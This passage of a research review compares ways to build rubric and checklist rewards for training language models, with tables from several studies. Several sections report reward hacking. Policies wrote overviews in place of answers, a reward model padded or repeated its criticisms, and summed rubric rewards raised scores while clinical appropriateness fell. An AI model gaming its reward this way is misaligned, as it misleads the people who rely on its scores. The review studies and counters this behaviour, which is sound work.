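Wang and colleagues credit the experts' standards with a gain of 3.3 points on HealthBench, from 47.3 to 50.5. But the rubrics based on the standards were only 0.9 points ahead before the audit, and the other 2.4 points came with the audit, which models carry out. The rubrics without standards also came from other datasets, so the standards are not the only difference between the two sets. Each result comes from a single run, and AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

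The extra teaching added 3 points on HealthBench. But it also gave the policy good answers from a stronger model, which might have helped regardless of which standards they addressed. A run with the same number of answers for randomly chosen standards would have shown whether the diagnosis mattered.

The paper's main results apply the full method to three generations of Qwen models. HealthBench scores rose by 15 to 18 points, while gains on two multiple-choice medical exams were below 1.5 points in five of six cases. The policies therefore improved mostly on a test that is also graded with rubrics. The researchers had chosen which version of each policy to keep by its score on 500 of the 5,000 HealthBench prompts.

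Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, also used a fixed set of standards, but based them on experts' judgements of actual outputs. Their shared rubric applies the same four criteria to every prompt. A good search query keeps what the user wants to know (weight 0.35), names the key people, dates or places (0.25), adds specific terms (0.25) and is cleanly written (0.15). The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 2.

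The paper says the experts explained their grades, but its annotation protocol records the explanations as four scores from 0 to 2, on the same four points that became the criteria. The experts may have said more, but the paper includes no written comments. The method is therefore less closely tied to human critiques than its description suggests. The check on the judge's agreement with the experts was also limited. It used the same 100 examples that supplied the judge's scoring anchors, and the paper reports no figure for the agreement. The experiment uses general questions from a public dataset, not financial documents.

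Its results do allow an estimate of what the rubric added. The measure is how often the three top search results contain the answer:

| Query | Answer in top three results |
|---|---|
| The user's question, unchanged | 71.9% |
| Rewritten after training with a pass/fail reward | 68.0% |
| Rewritten after training with a graded automatic measure | 71.9% |
| Rewritten after training with the graded measure and the rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

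The best rubric reward scored six points higher than the pass/fail reward. Four of those points came from the graded automatic measure, which only brought the policy back to the level of the unchanged question, and the rubric added about two. Some of the four points may have another cause, because the training system replaced groups of answers that had all received the same reward in the graded runs but not in the pass/fail run.

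The two-point gain is modest but probably real. The test had about 9,000 questions, and the gain was similar whether the rubric made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers about one point out of 100 higher. The rubric hardly raised the share of groups with varying rewards (41% without it, 44–45% with it), so it seems to have helped by steering the policy towards better queries.

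### Criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts without asking an expert to write any. A model received the prompt and a reference answer and wrote criteria that covered several aspects of quality, each checkable on its own. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini the scientific ones. The target was 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, but the average was 7.5, so most rubrics were close to the minimum. The model put every criterion into one of four categories, and the researchers gave each category a weight:

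| Category | Weight | Share of medical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | 13.1% |

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of the amount of a dissolved salt) and recommends starting with about 150. The two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq. If the reference answer is wrong, or another dose is equally defensible, the policy loses points for a good answer.

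Gunjal and colleagues intend to phrase pitfalls positively, but the pitfall in this rubric begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge that read it literally would reward answers that leave out those risks.

A science prompt is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word does not exist and is probably a garbled "emulsifiers", but the model-written rubric has an important criterion that requires the answer to explain immulcifiers, which makes the mistake part of the reward. An expert would probably have caught it.

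Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared the rubrics with Likert scores, where the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10. In the version published at ICLR in 2026, they report that the best rubric reward beat the Likert score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond in relative terms. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best reward came from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, instead of adding up separate verdicts. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than per-prompt rubrics.

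GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from the policy learning what this judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more reliable, because the questions have known answers.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, tested on 1,000 others, and included the rubrics physicians had written for the benchmark.

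| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric gained 12 points over the plain score. Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for 7.8 of those points, and turning the reference into a rubric added the other 4.2. The paper reports that even the weakest rubric variant was significantly better than scoring against a reference, but the gap is 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts.

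The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, even though they were written for the same benchmark that supplied the test. The model's 1.1-point lead is too small to show that its rubrics are better, since what looks like the same model-written setup scores 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. This result counts against the view in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that expert authorship explains its strong results. Instruction-following may depend more on guessing what a user means, as in the Spanish example, but nobody has run the equivalent comparison for instruction-following.

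Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the model-written rubrics. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the category labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls did not change it. They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write because it has to anticipate which mistakes the policy will make, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

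### Criteria from failed answers

A model can identify mistakes by reading answers that contain them instead of guessing. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which works this way. Four small Qwen2.5 models of different sizes each answered 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then read the answers and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, weighting each item from 0 to 100.

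To test whether the failed answers helped, they also had the large model write checklists from the instructions alone. On FollowBench, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints, the policy met every constraint 71.4% of the time before training, 72.8% after training on checklists from instructions alone, and 75.3% after training on checklists from failed answers. On InFoBench, a similar benchmark, policies trained on the two kinds of checklist did equally well.

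The judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears three times, the system averages the program's result with the judge's score. The two can catch each other's mistakes. For example, one instruction asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one answer is a jumble of Spanish and fragments of other languages. The program gave this answer 100, and the judge with the checklist gave it 0. Without the checklist, the same judge gave it 100, the same score as the correct translation.

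In early runs, some policies learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, and these overviews still met many of the criteria. The researchers therefore added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone.

RLCF trains the policy with direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the one that does better on the checklist becomes the preferred answer. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They compared the checklists with Skywork and ArmoRM, two highly ranked reward models, and with the same judge working without a checklist. Every policy started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval, in the third column, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The last two columns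 are win rates against another model on general requests.

| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

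Checklists were the only method that improved all five scores, but the paper's title is too broad, because Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. The comparison with the same judge is the most informative, because only the checklist differs. Adding it raised the score by 5 points on FollowBench and 8 on InFoBench.

The checklists nevertheless predicted which answer people prefer less accurately than both reward models in most categories of RewardBench, a standard test of this. In ordinary chat they were right 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.9% for ArmoRM, and on safety 71.4%, compared with 90.5%. Agreement with people on pairs of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward will train a policy. The same caution applies to the clinicians' checklist, since its best evidence is how it scored 109 pairs of notes.

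The checklist only picked the better of two answers written before training began, so the policy had little chance to find weaknesses in it. With GRPO, the policy writes new answers throughout training and can learn which ones the judge scores too highly. Grading also took about four days on eight high-end GPUs, although averaging 5 scores instead of 25 cut this by more than half and kept most of the benefit.

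### Criteria from a web search

Failed answers reveal common mistakes, but a model may not know what a good answer to a specialist question should contain. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, the model that writes the rubric looks this up first. It searches in several rounds, using earlier results to choose the next query, and collects facts, requirements and typical errors. It then turns them into short criteria, and the reward is the share of these criteria that an answer meets.

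The researchers first taught Qwen3-8B to use a search tool, then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 prompts, changing only the source of the rubrics. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test models on research tasks, and GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge.

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
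| Existing rubrics from the training data | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 with search | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini with search | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| The policy itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

On the research tasks, the rubrics GPT-5 wrote using search gained at most half a point over existing rubrics. The differences are larger on the multiple-choice tests, though no source is best on both. The paper describes the existing rubrics as expert-authored, but models wrote two of their four sources, Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science sets. The comparison also has no run in which GPT-5 or Gemini writes rubrics without searching, so it doesn't show how much the evidence from the searches contributed.

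Basing criteria on evidence can make them too specific. For a question about whether artificial turf causes lung damage, one criterion requires the answer to cite a particular study's finding that athletes' lung function fell by 0.039 litres a year. An excellent answer could easily leave that out.

After each round of training, the policy searches and writes the rubrics for its next round. Three rounds worked for the 8-billion-parameter model. When the researchers deliberately kept training a 30-billion-parameter model, its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down completely in the fifth. The share of rewards at or near 0 or 1 had already risen from 5% to almost 20% in the third round. The researchers suggest stopping when this share exceeds 15% or twice the previous round's share, whichever is higher. This rule gave a full round's warning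 at two model sizes, which isn't much evidence for the exact threshold.

### Which of these start from a human critique

| Study | Who wrote the criteria | Starting point | Human critique of an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* | Experts | The user's intent, after reading model answers | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Models, from experts' standards | Experts' general knowledge | Only in later corrections |
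| Bansal and colleagues | Not stated | Experts' grades of 100 outputs | Partly: scores, no written comments |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Models | Reference answers | No |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Models | Failed answers from small models | No, a model finds the faults |
| *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* | Models | Web searches | No |

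In these studies, a policy usually learns more when a judge scores with criteria than when the same judge scores without them, and this holds for criteria from several sources. None of the studies tests whether distilling written critiques into criteria works.

The evidence for using critiques in particular is indirect. Model-written pitfalls did not help in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, and checklists written after reading failed answers did better on FollowBench than checklists written without them. Both results suggest that it helps to have seen the policy's mistakes, as a critic has. But RLCF got this benefit without any people, and physicians' own rubrics were no better than a model's. To improve on model-written criteria, human critiques would need to identify faults that a strong model reading the same answers would miss. None of these studies compared criteria from an expert's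 comments with criteria from a model's comments on the same answers, with the prompts, judge and training held fixed.

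## Training a model on human critiques to write rubrics

When Zhou and colleagues distilled clinicians' comments by prompting, they got a single fixed list for all notes. Rubrics written for each case keep more detail, but experts can't comment on every case in advance. Another approach is to train a model on a limited number of critiques until it can write the points an expert would probably raise about a case no expert has seen. Li and colleagues' system, EnGRICH, learns from 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques, then extends what it has learned to 48,000 pairs labeled only with which answer is better.

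The critiques come from HelpSteer3, a dataset that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. At least three annotators compared each pair of answers, rated how much better one was, and justified the choice in one or two sentences (10 to 50 words), which is enough to explain what decided it but not much else. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. The full dataset has about 40,000 pairs.

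### Right choices for the wrong reasons

EnGRICH trains a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. Developers usually train such a model with GRPO and reward it whenever it picks the answer that people preferred. A model that guesses between the two answers is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct guess.

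*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model agreeing with a human expert for different reasons. A user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and a message about playing in advance to relieve stress. The expert preferred answer B because answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and goes over 100 characters, although B doesn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but for its emoji and neatly labelled options. It found none of the expert's four points, while the larger o3 found three.

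The researchers ran this comparison on 19 models. Each model listed its five main reasons, and its score was the share of the human's points that appeared among them. The best models scored only about 0.4. This is some evidence that people notice things strong models miss, a question the studies of model-written criteria left open. However, a model can score low either because it missed the real fault or because it found a different real fault, and newer models may do better.

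Training a reward model on preference labels alone makes its reasons worse. In the same study, the share of points made by humans that the model recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

### From a critique to a rubric

EnGRICH prepares two helper models before it trains the reward model:

1. Qwen3.7-Max, a large model from Alibaba, turns each of the 12,000 human critiques into a reference rubric, a short list of what Li and colleagues call key points. Each key point is a specific claim about one of the two answers.
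2. The rubric generator, a small model, learns to write these reference rubrics. It receives the prompt and both answers, but not the critique or the preferred answer, so it has to work out what the annotator would have pointed out.
3. The reward model, still untrained, critiques the same pairs. Qwen3.7-Max marks each key point in the generator's rubrics as matched, missing or incorrect, and a second small model, the verifier, learns to reproduce these marks.

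The second step resembles Yoshida and colleagues' test of whether a rubric lets a model predict an expert's comment. But EnGRICH changes the generator's weights, whereas Yoshida and colleagues revise a written rubric.

These rubrics grade the reward model's critique, not the policy's answer. For example, one key point in the verifier's instructions is that answer B gives 3009.6 for a product that should be 2508. The verifier marks the point as matched if the critique mentions the error and gives the right product, missing if it only calls B less detailed, and incorrect if it describes B's calculation as correct. Partial coverage counts as missing.

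### The Keypoint-F1 score

Let *m*, *u* and *e* be the numbers of key points marked matched, missing and incorrect. Precision is the share of the addressed points that the critique gets right, and recall is the share of all points that it gets right:

P = m / (m + e)  R = m / (m + u + e)

Keypoint-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). This equals 2 divided by (1/P + 1/R). The sum 1/P + 1/R is (m + e)/m + (m + u + e)/m, or (2m + u + 2e)/m, and so

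Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

As a constructed example, suppose the rubric for the two advertisements has the expert's four points and a fifth point, that B labels each of its options. A critique notices that A never names the product, that B leaves out playing in advance, and that B labels its options. It doesn't mention the hashtags, and it wrongly claims that A stays within the limit. Then m = 3, u = 1 and e = 1, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and the score is 6/9, or 0.67.

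If the critique had left out its false claim about the limit, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75. If it had got the limit right, the score would be 8/9, or 0.89. Making a false claim therefore lowers the score more than leaving the claim out, unless the critique matches no points, in which case the score is zero either way.

The formula counts an error only if it contradicts a key point, so a critique that invents three more faults in A, none of them in the rubric, still scores 0.67. The reward model could in principle pad its critiques without lowering its score, although Li and colleagues found that EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other methods. The score also depends on the generator, because if the generator writes a false key point, the reward model earns credit for repeating it.

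### Credit only for correct preferences

During training, the reward model writes eight critiques of each pair, each ending in a choice. A critique in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. One with the wrong choice gets 0, whatever its Keypoint-F1. One with the right choice gets 1 plus half its Keypoint-F1, so the critique above would get 1.33.

This rule is needed because a model can learn to write good critiques and still choose badly. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded their model only for matching human reasons, it began to make choices that contradicted its own reasoning. In RM-NLHF, a similar method introduced in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), giving credit for critiques with wrong choices lowered the average benchmark score from 64.8 to 62.8. However, the published 64.8 seems to be a mistake, because the seven scores behind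 it average 63.4. With that correction, the rule raised the average by only about 0.6 points.

Keypoint-F1 is most useful when all eight choices are right. If the reward depended only on labels, every critique would then get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from that pair. With Keypoint-F1, EnGRICH still reinforces the critiques that cover more of the key points.

### A second attempt when every choice is wrong

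If all eight choices are wrong, every reward is zero and the reward model again has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then picks one of the failed critiques at random and asks the model to revise it. The request includes the rubric and the verifier's marks, so the model can see which points it missed or misstated. It leaves out the preferred answer and the fact that the first choice was wrong.

If the revised critique ends in the right choice, it replaces the failed one. Otherwise the group stays the same. Suppose the revision scores 0.67 and so gets a reward of 1.33, while the other seven critiques get 0. The group average is 0.17. EnGRICH subtracts this average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the revision has an advantage of +1.17 and each of the others has −0.17. The update then treats the revision as if the model had written it without help, which encourages the model to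 find those points by itself next time.

With two options, a second attempt can also succeed by luck. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical analysis does not show that the hints work better than a second try without them. Their experiments do not show this either, because they compare the guided attempt with no second attempt.

### How the generator keeps learning

After the first stage, the generator has been trained on HelpSteer3 but not on critiques of, for example, mathematical proofs from another dataset. EnGRICH therefore continues to train it alongside the reward model.

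For each pair, the generator writes three or four rubrics, and the verifier scores the same eight critiques with each of them. A good rubric should give higher scores to critiques that end in the right choice. For every two critiques where one should rank above the other, the rubric gets log σ(difference in score), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A rubric that gives the better critique 0.8 and the worse one 0.3 gets −0.47, a tie gets −0.69, and the reverse order gets −0.97. The rubric's reward is the average of these values, and GRPO reinforces the rubrics whose reward is above the group's mean.

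For the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the generated rubric should also rank critiques with equally correct choices in the same order as the human-derived reference rubric does. The other 48,000 pairs supply only the preference label, so the generator learns nothing from a pair when all eight choices are right or all are wrong.

Human influence is therefore much weaker for most of the data. On pairs without critiques, the generator can earn reward for any key points that help identify the preferred answer, including points no annotator would have thought important. Li and colleagues note that this ranking does not guarantee agreement with human judgement on new kinds of data. Other methods look for new criteria during training by comparing answers, but do not start from human critiques.

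### Similarity scores instead of rubrics

RM-NLHF also trains a generative reward model on HelpSteer3 critiques, as does Wang, Liu and colleagues' method, which Li and colleagues call RC-GRPO. Both use the human critique only to score how closely the model's critique resembles it.

In RM-NLHF, GPT-5-mini extracts the main arguments from the model's critique and the human critique and calculates their overlap as an F1 score. A model critique with the right choice gets a bonus if the overlap exceeds 0.5. For pairs without a human critique, a second model predicts the reward. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time when it compared them with human critiques and 49% when it judged them alone.

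The similarity score was also easy to exploit. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the reward model wrote more and more criticisms to cover everything the human might have said. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so they had to tell the grader to check for repetition.

RC-GRPO has GPT-5 split each human critique into separate points. The reward model lists its reasons in order of importance, and another model matches each reason to at most one human point. The reward is Average Precision, which is higher when more points are matched and when the matching reasons come earlier. If the human made four points and the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the first and second match, it is 0.5. If the reward model prefers the wrong response, the reward is zero. The researchers say the method's main limitation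 is that it needs a human critique for every training pair.

EnGRICH also produces a single score for each critique, but it keeps the list the score is based on. It uses the list to guide the second attempt, and it can write a new list for pairs nobody has critiqued.

Some related methods use no human critiques. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a rubric generator and a judge together, using only preference labels. *R-Align* (2026) checks a reward model's reasons against reference explanations that Gemini 3 Pro wrote, and returns yes or no.

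### What the critiques added

Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-12B, and tested them on seven benchmarks that require choosing the better answer. The averages in the last four rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
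| Preference labels only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |
| EnGRICH without a second attempt | 68.26 | 69.29 |
| EnGRICH with rubrics used only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs | 67.19 | 67.36 |
| EnGRICH without Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 66.94 | 68.15 |
| EnGRICH with the generator frozen after its first stage | 66.24 | 66.68 |

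EnGRICH beat RM-NLHF by about three points with both base models. RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO did no better, or barely better, than training on preference labels, although each had shown a clear gain in its own paper. RC-GRPO was at a disadvantage because it could train on only the 12,000 pairs with critiques. EnGRICH did not beat a published 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on different data, which averaged 71.15.

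Freezing the generator hurt performance the most. With Gemma3-12B, the frozen version did worse than training on labels alone. Using its rubrics on all 60,000 pairs was also worse than leaving out rubrics for the 48,000 pairs without critiques. On HelpSteer3, freezing the generator lowered scores by less than a point with Gemma3-12B and not at all with Qwen3-4B, but on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, it lowered them by about six points with both. What the generator learned from HelpSteer3 critiques apparently did not transfer to other kinds of questions without further training, most of which relied on labels.

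Keypoint-F1 mattered most for the critiques themselves. With Gemma3-12B, removing it lowered the critiques' overlap with human ones from 19.4 to 15.0 on a scale of 100. Among correct choices, the share whose critique did not match the human's main arguments rose from 17% to 26%. Overlap is low even with the full method, but each human critique is only a sentence or two and may leave out valid points.

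The most direct test of the critiques kept the same 60,000 labeled pairs and changed only how many came with critiques (none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000). More critiques consistently improved the benchmark scores, the reward model's critiques and the generated rubrics, and even a small number helped. The verifier improved only marginally, so the base model might work as the verifier without training.

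This experiment still does not isolate the effect of the human critiques. Removing them also removed the reference rubrics that Qwen3.7-Max had written, so the generator had no examples of good rubrics from a much stronger model. A fairer control would have Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics for the same pairs without reading the critiques. If those rubrics worked as well, the benefit would come from the stronger model.

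People wrote the critiques, but language models did almost everything after that. Qwen3.7-Max extracted the key points, and GPT-5.5 judged both the reward model's critiques and the rubrics. GPT-5.5 counted a rubric as correct if every key point was true of the answers, so a rubric could pass without including what the annotator cared about. The seven benchmarks are better evidence than GPT-5.5's judgments because most compare the model's choices with human preferences or verifiable answers.

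### From the reward model to the policy

Finally, Li and colleagues used the Gemma3-12B reward models to train a small Qwen3 policy for 100 steps of GRPO on HelpSteer3 prompts. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model compared them in a tournament that eliminated an answer after two losses. The reward depended on the final rank, from 1 for first place to 0 for last, with 0.71 for third.

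| Policy's score, by reward model used | None (before training) | Preference labels only | RC-GRPO | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.84 | 83.73 | 83.55 | 84.10 | 87.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 39.63 | 40.54 | 40.21 | 40.43 | 42.80 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 15.24 | 19.19 | 18.87 | 19.74 | 21.43 |

Only the policy trained with EnGRICH improved on all three tests, beating the next best by 1.7 to 3.0 points. In creative writing, it improved by six points, while training with a reward model that learned only from labels gave an improvement of about four.

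This stage does not use the generator or verifier, so the policy receives only a rank. The reward model's critiques explain its choices, but there is no list of criteria that an expert could read and correct.

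## Grading a response and combining the verdicts into a reward

The policy trained with EnGRICH learned from a rank. More often, the reward comes from a formula that combines a judge's verdicts on separate criteria. Most research has focused on writing better criteria, not on the formula. But a policy can learn different things from the same criteria, depending on how the judge applies them and how the formula combines the verdicts.

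### One verdict per criterion or one score for the list

The basic weighted score uses what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. In implicit aggregation, the judge returns a single score for the whole rubric and decides how much each criterion counts. Implicit aggregation gave the best reward in their experiments, but a developer who uses it can't see which criterion lowered an answer's score.

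An explicit judge can work through the list in one request or make a separate request for each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source library that makes separate requests. When a judge grades several qualities at once, its verdict on one tends to affect its verdict on another. A fluent plan for the reading-app study might then get credit for justifying the number of pupils when it only states the number. Separate verdicts also let a developer compare the judge with human graders on each criterion and find the criteria it grades unreliably.

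Separate requests add up quickly in training. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, used 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. If every rubric had 30 criteria, the judge would give 7,680 verdicts per policy update. In every setting they measured, judging took longer than any other stage of training.

Judges usually answer yes or no. Graded levels could separate good answers from adequate ones, but they are harder to apply exactly. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion about factual accuracy. It matched 38–58% of the time on four criteria with graded levels, though it was usually within one level. The test had only one yes/no criterion, so part of the gap may come from differences in what the criteria asked about.

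Autorubric also lets the judge answer that it cannot tell whether a response meets a criterion. The developer chooses whether to drop that criterion, give no credit for it, or give partial credit. Dropping it also removes its weight from the denominator, so a response too vague to judge is not penalized on that criterion. In training, this could encourage vague responses.

Negative weights can push a score below zero. Autorubric and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when a policy trains on summed verdicts, both clip such scores to 0. Under the reading-app rubric, an empty plan scores 0. A plan that contains only the unsupported causal claim, or that claim plus either the reading test or the number of pupils, scores between −0.4 and −0.1 without clipping and 0 with it. Clipping reduces the number of different scores from 13 to 10, and a policy that writes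 plans this weak gets no signal to drop the claim. Clipping also affects better plans in the same group. In the group of four plans used earlier to explain GRPO, it raises plan D from −0.1 to 0 and the average from 0.575 to 0.6, which reduces plan B's small positive advantage to zero.

Like Gunjal and colleagues, Yazdani and colleagues prevent negative scores by giving a response credit for avoiding a pitfall. An empty reading-app plan then earns 4 of 14 points because it claims nothing. The rubric that Yoshida and colleagues learned from a reviewer's comments has the same weakness, since nearly all its criteria describe faults. If every criterion describes a fault, Autorubric starts each answer at 1 and subtracts for each fault, so an empty answer could get full marks.

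### Two plans with the same score

Two plans for the reading-app study might both avoid the unsupported claim and score 5/10. The first explains how pupils are assigned to groups but meets none of the other criteria. The second names a reading test and justifies the number of pupils but doesn't explain the assignment. The expert probably wouldn't consider them equal. Someone running the first study could still choose a test later, while someone running the second might put the keenest readers in the app group and mistakenly attribute their progress to the app. Researchers use the term compensation when points for less important criteria make up for missing an important one, as they do here.

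A larger weight on the assignment would settle this comparison but wouldn't solve the general problem. The other criteria can together make up for a failed criterion unless its weight exceeds the sum of theirs, and at most one criterion in a rubric can have a weight that large.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains why an optimizer is drawn to compensation. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, the expected reward under a weighted sum of positive criteria is

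expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Raising any pᵢ by one percentage point adds a fixed amount to the objective that depends only on the criterion's weight. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If the two criteria have equal weights, the reminder is the easier way to earn the same points. This argument is only about the objective and does not prove that training with GRPO must lead the model to favor the easier criterion.

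Before any training, the researchers tested what the reward encouraged by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no larger than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer that omitted its most important advice could therefore still get a higher reward by mentioning one more item.

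They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts and measured two scores. The first, the one usually reported, was on HealthBench's own prompt-specific rubrics. The second, which they call appropriateness, was on a separate set of HealthBench criteria written by physicians and kept out of training. These cover, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, more than half of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

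Answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

### Criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids every pitfall. That weight is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the group. The model also rewrites each group as a single description ending in a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer lose the group's entire weight. The grouping and rewriting happen once, before training.

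Suppose ProRubric put the assignment criterion and the causal-claim pitfall in one group (weight 9) and the criteria for the test and the number of pupils in another (weight 5). The plan that only explains the assignment would then score 9/14, or 0.64, and the plan that covers only the test and the number of pupils would score 5/14, or 0.36. The expert would probably rank them in the same order. Plan B, which meets every positive criterion but makes the unsupported claim, would fall from 0.6 to 0.36.

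Grouping also changes how much the policy gains by improving on each criterion. Suppose the policy names a test in 80% of plans and, independently, justifies the number of pupils in 30%. Under the sum, naming a test ten percentage points more often adds 0.03 to the expected reward, and justifying the number ten points more often adds 0.02. Under the grouped rule, these gains are 0.011 and 0.029, so the larger gain comes from the criterion the policy usually misses.

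But the result depends heavily on the groups. If the model had put the assignment, the test and the number in one group and the causal claim in another, both plans would score 4/14 and the expert's distinction would vanish again. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the paper shows how ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizes an emergency | 59 |
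| Explains the possible causes | 118 |
| Describes the tests to expect | 36 |
| Communicates clearly | 20 |

An answer that fails to send this person for urgent care but passes the other three groups would still earn 174 of 233 points, or 75%. The researchers acknowledge that passing some groups can make up for failing another, but this example suggests that this can happen even when the failed group covers the most important decision. A group's weight also depends on how many criteria it contains, which is a poor guide to how much it matters.

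The controlled experiments changed one thing at a time. Each trained row is an average over three training runs.

| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled and trivial ones removed | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
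| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
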